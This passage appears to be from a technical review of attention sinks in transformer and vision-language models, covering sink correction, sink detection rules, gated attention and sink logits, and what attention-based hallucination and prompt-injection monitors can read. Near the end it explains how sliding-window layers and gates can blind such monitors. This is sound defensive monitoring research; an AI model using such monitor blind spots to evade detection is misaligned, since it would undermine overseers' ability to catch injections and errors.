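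The studies by Van Dijk and by Vazhentsev and colleagues each scored one answer per question, so their data, like SinkProbe's, can't show whether a signal detects a hard question or a wrong answer. If attention still improved on probabilities in telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question, it would be adding information about the answer itself.

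## Correcting for sinks and training models without them

A developer can correct an existing model's attention maps for sinks, or train a model that forms almost no sinks. Both approaches make the maps easier to read, but both can hide how active each head is.

### Masking, value norms and the sink weight

The simplest correction is to delete the sink from the recorded map and divide the other weights by $1-a_t$, where $a_t$ is the weight on the sink, so that they sum to 1 again.

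This changes only the monitor's copy of the attention map, so it doesn't harm the model the way deleting the first tokens from a chatbot's memory does. It corrects scores that compare parts of the text. The lookback ratio, for example, no longer moves when the only change is a stronger sink.

But masking discards the implicit gate. Suppose one head gives 0.10 of its attention to the sink, 0.81 to "capital" and 0.09 to "Australia", while another gives the same tokens 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001. After masking, both heads show 0.90 on "capital" and 0.10 on "Australia", although the first operates at 90% of its possible strength and the second at 1%. The rescaling also multiplies any accidental difference between the second head's small weights by 100.

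A monitor can weight each token by the length of the vector that the head copies from it, without needing a list of sinks. This reduces the weight of sinks with small value vectors and keeps those that carry content. It also preserves the gate's effect, provided that the monitor records the lengths themselves. If the monitor converts them to shares of the total, a nearly closed head looks as active as an open one.

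Lengths still leave out direction, which matters most when a head is nearly closed. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.90 and a value vector of length 0.1, while 100 other tokens each have a weight of 0.001 and a value vector of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09. The lengths of the other contributions add up to 0.10, but their vector sum has a length of only 0.01. Comparing lengths therefore attributes about half of the output to the sink, when it makes up nearly all of it.

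The third option is to mask the sink but keep its weight $a_t$ as a separate feature. With a single sink, this loses no information, since multiplying the masked weights by $1-a_t$ restores the original map. A classifier can then learn separately from how active a head is and from how it distributes attention over the other tokens. However, this adds one feature per head (1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B), and the sink weight still depends on the length of the text.

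A monitor without a classifier can weight each head by its gate value. If the heads with gates of 0.90 and 0.01 had lookback ratios of 0.20 and 0.80 after masking, their plain average would be 0.50. The gate-weighted average would be 0.21, close to the ratio of the head with the larger gate value.

### How to find the sinks

The simplest rule is to treat the first token as the sink. This misses delimiters that act as sinks later in the text, and in some models it picks the wrong token. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) located the main text sink in ten vision-language models. It was a newline in the system prompt in InternVL3-8B, and the turn marker just after the start token in the three Gemma 4 models.

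A second rule sets a threshold on attention. Zhang, Martin and colleagues worked mainly with V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box marking each object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times its equal share of the attention on the image. This threshold is lower for larger images, falling from 38% of the image's attention with 261 image tokens to 3% with 3,300 and 0.8% with 12,400.

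This may partly explain why Qwen3-VL-2B changed category. Its sinks held 12% of the image attention on V\*, below the 15% that Zhang, Martin and colleagues required to call a model sink-bearing, but 17% and 20% on two sets of larger images.

Attention alone also can't distinguish a sink from a relevant token. In InternVL3-8B, 85% of the tokens above the threshold lay inside the target box. The researchers could exclude these tokens because the dataset marks where the object is, information a monitor doesn't have.

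A third rule flags tokens with massive activations in known coordinates. *Don't Deceive Me* (2025) uses coordinates 1415 and 2533 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same two that spike in LLaMA2-7B, and coordinates 2624 and 3584 for InternVL2-8B. The printed formula reduces each token's vector to a single number, which leaves no coordinates to compare. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues presumably mean to divide each coordinate by the vector's root mean square and flag the token if one of the listed coordinates is still very large. An ordinary coordinate would then be near 1, and the larger spike in LLaMA2-7B would be about 55. The rule needs a new list of coordinates for each model, and it misses sinks that form without spikes, as in the models trained with DynamicTanh.

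Zhang, Martin and colleagues propose a fourth rule, based on the direction of a token's key. If $\bar k$ is the average key of the image tokens, they compute

$$c_j=\cos\big(k_j-\bar k,\;k_{\text{text sink}}-\bar k\big)$$

and expect sinks to have values near 1. The table compares this rule with two others on some of the models. It gives the AUROC for separating attention-defined sinks from the other image tokens, at the layer where the sinks are strongest.

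| Model | Key points towards text sink | Small value vector | Large residual-stream vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The rules agree on the first three models and disagree on Gemma 4, where the sinks' value vectors are not small. The late layers of the two smallest Gemma models reuse keys and values from much earlier layers, which may cause part of the disagreement in those models.

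A rule with an AUROC of 0.99 can still fail to pick out the sinks. Gemma-4-E2B has two or three sinks among about 1,080 image tokens, so at that AUROC about 11 ordinary tokens can rank above a typical sink. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues took as many top-ranked tokens as there were sinks, only 7% of those tokens were sinks. For the Qwen, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral models in the table, the figure was 95% or more.

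Changing the question tests the definition of a sink more directly. When the researchers replaced each question with a generic prompt, 73% to 92% of the tokens that were sinks in either run were sinks in both. A monitor could use the same test, but it would require a second pass through the model.

The safest correction rule is probably the one Fu, Zeng and colleagues suggest, which removes a token from the attention map only if it receives high attention and has a small value vector. A heavily attended token therefore stays in the map if the head copies something substantial from it.

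### Removing the sinks from vision-language models

Masking a recorded map can't show whether the model needs its sinks. To test this, Zhang, Martin and colleagues edited the keys inside the model. With $\hat u$ for the direction of the text sink's key, they selected image tokens with a $c_j$ above 0.5 and moved the part of each key along $\hat u$ to the median for the image:

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\big(k_j\cdot\hat u-\text{median}_i(k_i\cdot\hat u)\big)\,\hat u$$

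They skipped any layer in which more than 2% of the image tokens qualified. They left queries and values unchanged, so the edit kept each token's content and removed only the unusual attention it attracted.

A smaller experiment on 20 images supports the choice of $\hat u$. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, deleting $\hat u$ from the sinks' keys reduced their share of the image attention from 68% to zero, while deleting a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their combined share from zero to 97%. With a random key of the same length, they received 4%.

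Seven of the ten models had strong image sinks. In four of those seven, every layer attends to the whole text. The table shows how the full edit affected these four models on V\*.

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Most-attended image token lies on the target | Question's attention on the text sink | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% |
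| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% |

The largest share fell about fivefold in Qwen3-VL-4B and 28-fold in Pixtral, a drop the paper describes as an order of magnitude. The attention the sinks had held went to the text sink, and attention on the target object did not rise. The object often became the most-attended part of the image only because the sinks no longer outranked it.

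Accuracy barely changed because the two kinds of sink are nearly interchangeable in these models. An image sink's value vector is about as short as the text sink's and points in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.8. At the layer where the image sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the image attention, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the head's output. The text sink's contribution was 38% to 66% as long as the output. A short value vector can still dominate the output when the other contributions are weak or cancel out.

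The edit can lower a model's accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B lost 7 points on V\* and 13 to 14 points on the larger images. In its second layer, the edit had created a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times its equal share of attention. Limiting the edit to the upper three-quarters of the layers brought accuracy on V\* back to 65%, about the same as in a repeat run without the edit. A monitor can avoid this risk by editing the keys in a separate pass that only produces the map, while the unedited model writes the answer.

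Masking the attention map worked less well than the key edit. The researchers set every image token above 100 times its equal share to zero and averaged the results over the upper half of the layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended token then lay on the target in 20% of images, compared with 45% after the key edit. Some sinks remained because they were just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10 times the equal share removed more sinks but also removed tokens on the object. In InternVL3-8B, which has hardly any sinks, masking at the lower threshold reduced the hit rate from 62% to 5%.

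#### The exception of Gemma 4

Most layers of Gemma 4 use a sliding window, so each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. When a large image comes between the text sink and the question, the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink in those layers. A few image tokens receive 63% to 81% of the image attention instead.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested whether these tokens replace the missing text sink by cutting the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and most of the difference went to the text before the image. Little went to the text sink, and the smaller image was also coarser, so the window may not explain the whole change.

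These image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. At the layer where they are strongest, their contribution to the attention output is 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the output itself, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. A monitor that masks these sinks would remove the largest part of what the layer copies, while one that weights attention by value norms would keep them.

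It is less certain how much Gemma's answers depend on these sinks. The key edit barely removed them, reducing the largest share in Gemma-4-12B only from 15% to 13%. The edited model's first-token probabilities still diverged noticeably from the original's on V\* (0.53), but the divergence was only 0.002 on one of the sets of larger images. The researchers have not explained this difference.

### Heatmaps as evidence of grounding

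In an attention heatmap laid over a photograph, a bright spot in an empty corner is weak evidence that the model ignored the object in question. People often read the bright spots as the evidence a model used for its answer. But in Qwen3-VL-8B before the edit, the brightest spot never lay on the object, and the model still answered 73% of the questions correctly.

A bright spot on the object in an attention map doesn't prove grounding either. Zhang, Martin and colleagues also forced the sinks' attention onto the rest of the image, which raised attention on the object by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B but left accuracy flat. Their figures for how often the map highlights the object combine right and wrong answers. Anyone building a grounding monitor would need to know whether this happens more often when the answer is right. Covering the object and asking the question again would test more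 directly whether the model used it.

Jiao and colleagues did get better answers by moving attention in a different setting, where users falsely contradict a model's correct answer. Their method, GasEraser, moves attention from text sinks to the image in selected heads of the first 16 layers. They report a 48.2% reduction in how often LLaVA-1.5-7B was misled. The method changes the model's computation, so its success doesn't show that the original heatmap was a reliable record of what the model used.

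The choice of layers and heads can matter as much as the correction. At the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token lay on the target object in 80% of images without any edit. The sinks in this model appear about halfway through its layers and dominate the later ones. The heads that attend strongly to the object are mostly different from those with strong sinks. Heads that gave 80% of their image attention to sinks gave the object only a tenth of what it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image, while heads that gave sinks less than half gave the object 10 to 30 times that even share.

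A cleaned heatmap is still useful for finding the relevant part of an image. Zhang, Martin and colleagues cropped the most-attended region and showed it to the model again when the model's next-token entropy first exceeded a threshold. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and in 10% with the cleaned one. Across seven models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

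### Building another way to switch a head off

A model needs fewer sinks if its heads have another way to contribute nothing. Evan Miller proposed a minimal change in 2023, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. With $z_j$ for the scaled score of token $j$, the weight becomes

$$A_{t,j}=\frac{e^{z_j}}{1+\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

The weights no longer have to sum to 1, and the absolute level of the scores now matters. Scores of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0 give weights that sum to 0.98, while scores of −6, −9, −9.5 and −10 give weights that sum to 0.003. An ordinary softmax would give both sets the same weights. According to Su and colleagues, *From Attention to Activation* used this function and reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.

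OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a quantity that each head learns:

$$A_{t,j}=\frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{s}+\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The learned number $s$ is a sink logit, which acts like the attention score of a hypothetical token whose value vector is zero. Miller's version is the special case $s=0$. A real token can still be a sink in a model with sink logits. Fu, Zeng and colleagues report that the first token still receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has sink logits.

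Gated attention keeps the ordinary softmax and multiplies the head's output by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$o_t'=g_t\,o_t,\qquad g_t=\sigma(\tilde h_tW_g)$$

Here $\tilde h_t$ is the normalised residual stream of the current token and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The gate can be one number per head or one per coordinate of the head's output. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* tested both in models with 15 billion parameters. One gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.79. One gate per coordinate added 201 million and lowered it to 5.76. Gating the keys instead lowered it only to 6.02.

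Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the gate's input and granularity, using the same 7-billion-parameter design as in their normalisation tests. The sink ratio is again the share of heads with a strong sink.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Reads the current hidden state, one per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Reads the current hidden state, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
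| Reads the current hidden state, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed after training, one per coordinate | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Fixed after training, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Fixed after training, one for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Reads only the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Reads only the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Perplexity is nearly the same throughout, but the sinks mostly disappear only when each head has its own gate that responds to the context. A fixed gate can't change from one token to the next, and with a single gate for all heads, the model can't turn off one head while keeping another on, so many heads still need a sink. This agrees with the view that a sink lets a head switch off depending on the context.

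The paper says that the two best gates eliminate sinks entirely, which overstates ratios of 4.5% and 6.4%.

Developers generally have to choose such a design before training. Su and colleagues point out that adding gates, sink logits or a modified softmax to a finished model requires retraining it.

### Where the on-off information goes

In a gated model, the attention map can look much more informative than it is. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to "capital" and 0.10 to "Australia", but its gate is 0.10. It contributes exactly as much as an ordinary head that gives 0.90 to an empty sink, 0.09 to "capital" and 0.01 to "Australia". The gated head's map is the same as the ordinary head's map after the sink is masked and the remaining weights are renormalised, so only the gate shows how little the head contributes. A monitor that reads only the map will wrongly report that a nearly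 inactive head relies heavily on "capital".

The place to look depends on the design. LSE stands for $\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$, the logarithm of the ordinary softmax's denominator.

| Design | How far the head is on | Where a monitor can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax with an empty sink | $1-a_t$ | The attention weight on the sink |
| Learned sink logit | $\sigma(\text{LSE}-s)$ | The sum of the weights on real tokens |
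| One gate per head | $\sigma(\tilde h_tW_g)$ | The gate's output, outside the map |
| One gate per coordinate | No single number | The length of the head's output before and after the gate |

A head may need more than one of these corrections. For example, if a gated head still gives 0.20 of its attention to an empty first token and its gate is 0.50, its strength is $0.50\times0.80=0.40$. In DeepSeek-V4, a monitor would have to subtract both the invisible sink's share and the first token's.

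Sink logits also break formulas that existing detectors use. The first token's self-attention becomes $\sigma(z_{1,1}-s)$ instead of 1, which is 0.5 if the two scores are equal. The log-determinant gains a new term, and the first Laplacian eigenvalue is no longer the sink score minus 1. The divergence from uniform attention assumes that the weights sum to 1, so a developer would have to either rescale them, which would discard the gate, or count the invisible sink as an extra token.

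An explicit gate may also carry different information from a sink weight. A copying head in an ordinary model attends to the sink when no earlier token matches its query, so the sink weight partly indicates that there was no match. An explicit gate depends only on the current token's hidden state, not on how well the head's keys match the query. If the gate stays open when there is no good match, the head will spread its attention over poor matches. The lack of a good match would then show up in the shape of the attention map, and a detector trained on gates alone could miss it.

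Reading a gate is easy for anyone with access to the model's internals. Before the sigmoid, it is a linear function of the normalised residual stream, so a linear probe on the same vector could compute it. The gate contains no information that the residual stream lacks, but it picks out directions that the model uses to control its heads. It is also much smaller than an attention map, with one number per head and token.

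### What current models expose

Fast attention code doesn't return the attention weights, but it does compute the LSE for every token and head. This is enough to recover any single weight:

$$A_{t,j}=e^{z_{t,j}-\text{LSE}_t}$$

A monitor that only needs the weight on the first token can calculate it with one extra dot product per head. In Llama 3.1 8B, this takes about 131,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model. Fu, Zeng and colleagues used this shortcut to compute the implicit gate during training, and it increased training time by less than 2%. Attention Tracker could compute the last row of each selected map in a similar way. A method that looks for sinks anywhere in the text would still have to compute most of the map.

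The shortcut also works for sink logits. The output of a head with a sink logit equals the ordinary softmax output multiplied by $\sigma(\text{LSE}-s)$, so a developer can run the standard fast code, then multiply by this factor and record the factor for the monitor.

Most layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never compute attention weights, so no software can recover them. The Gemma 4 models that Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested have 35 to 48 layers, but only seven or eight use full attention. The other layers have attention maps that cover only the recent text.

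This could cause false alarms in an injection detector. Suppose Attention Tracker selects a head in a sliding-window layer because the head attends to the trusted instruction when tested on short sentences. In a long document, the instruction may lie outside the window. The head's attention to the instruction and its focus score are then exactly zero, whether or not the document contains an attack. A developer can avoid this by choosing heads only from full-attention layers, or by leaving a head out when its window doesn't reach the instruction.

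Attention can still provide useful signals in a gated model, since at least one attention-based detector has worked on one. Gupta and Tembey found that Attention Tracker was very good at detecting successful injections on a Qwen3.6 model, and Fu, Zeng and colleagues list Qwen3.6 among the models with gated attention.

The test doesn't show whether the gates helped, because Gupta and Tembey's other model, a Gemma 4, differs from Qwen in too many ways to serve as a control. Attention Tracker's ratio already leaves out the opening token, so weakening the sink on that token would change the score mainly by leaving more attention for the instruction and the data. That should make the ratio more stable.

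A fair comparison would use two models that differ only in their gates, like the pairs that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained. If SinkProbe relies on sinks to measure how active heads are, it should detect hallucinations less accurately on the gated model. Adding the gate values as features should then recover most of the lost accuracy. If it doesn't, the sink weights were probably informative for another reason, such as how well the head's keys matched its query.
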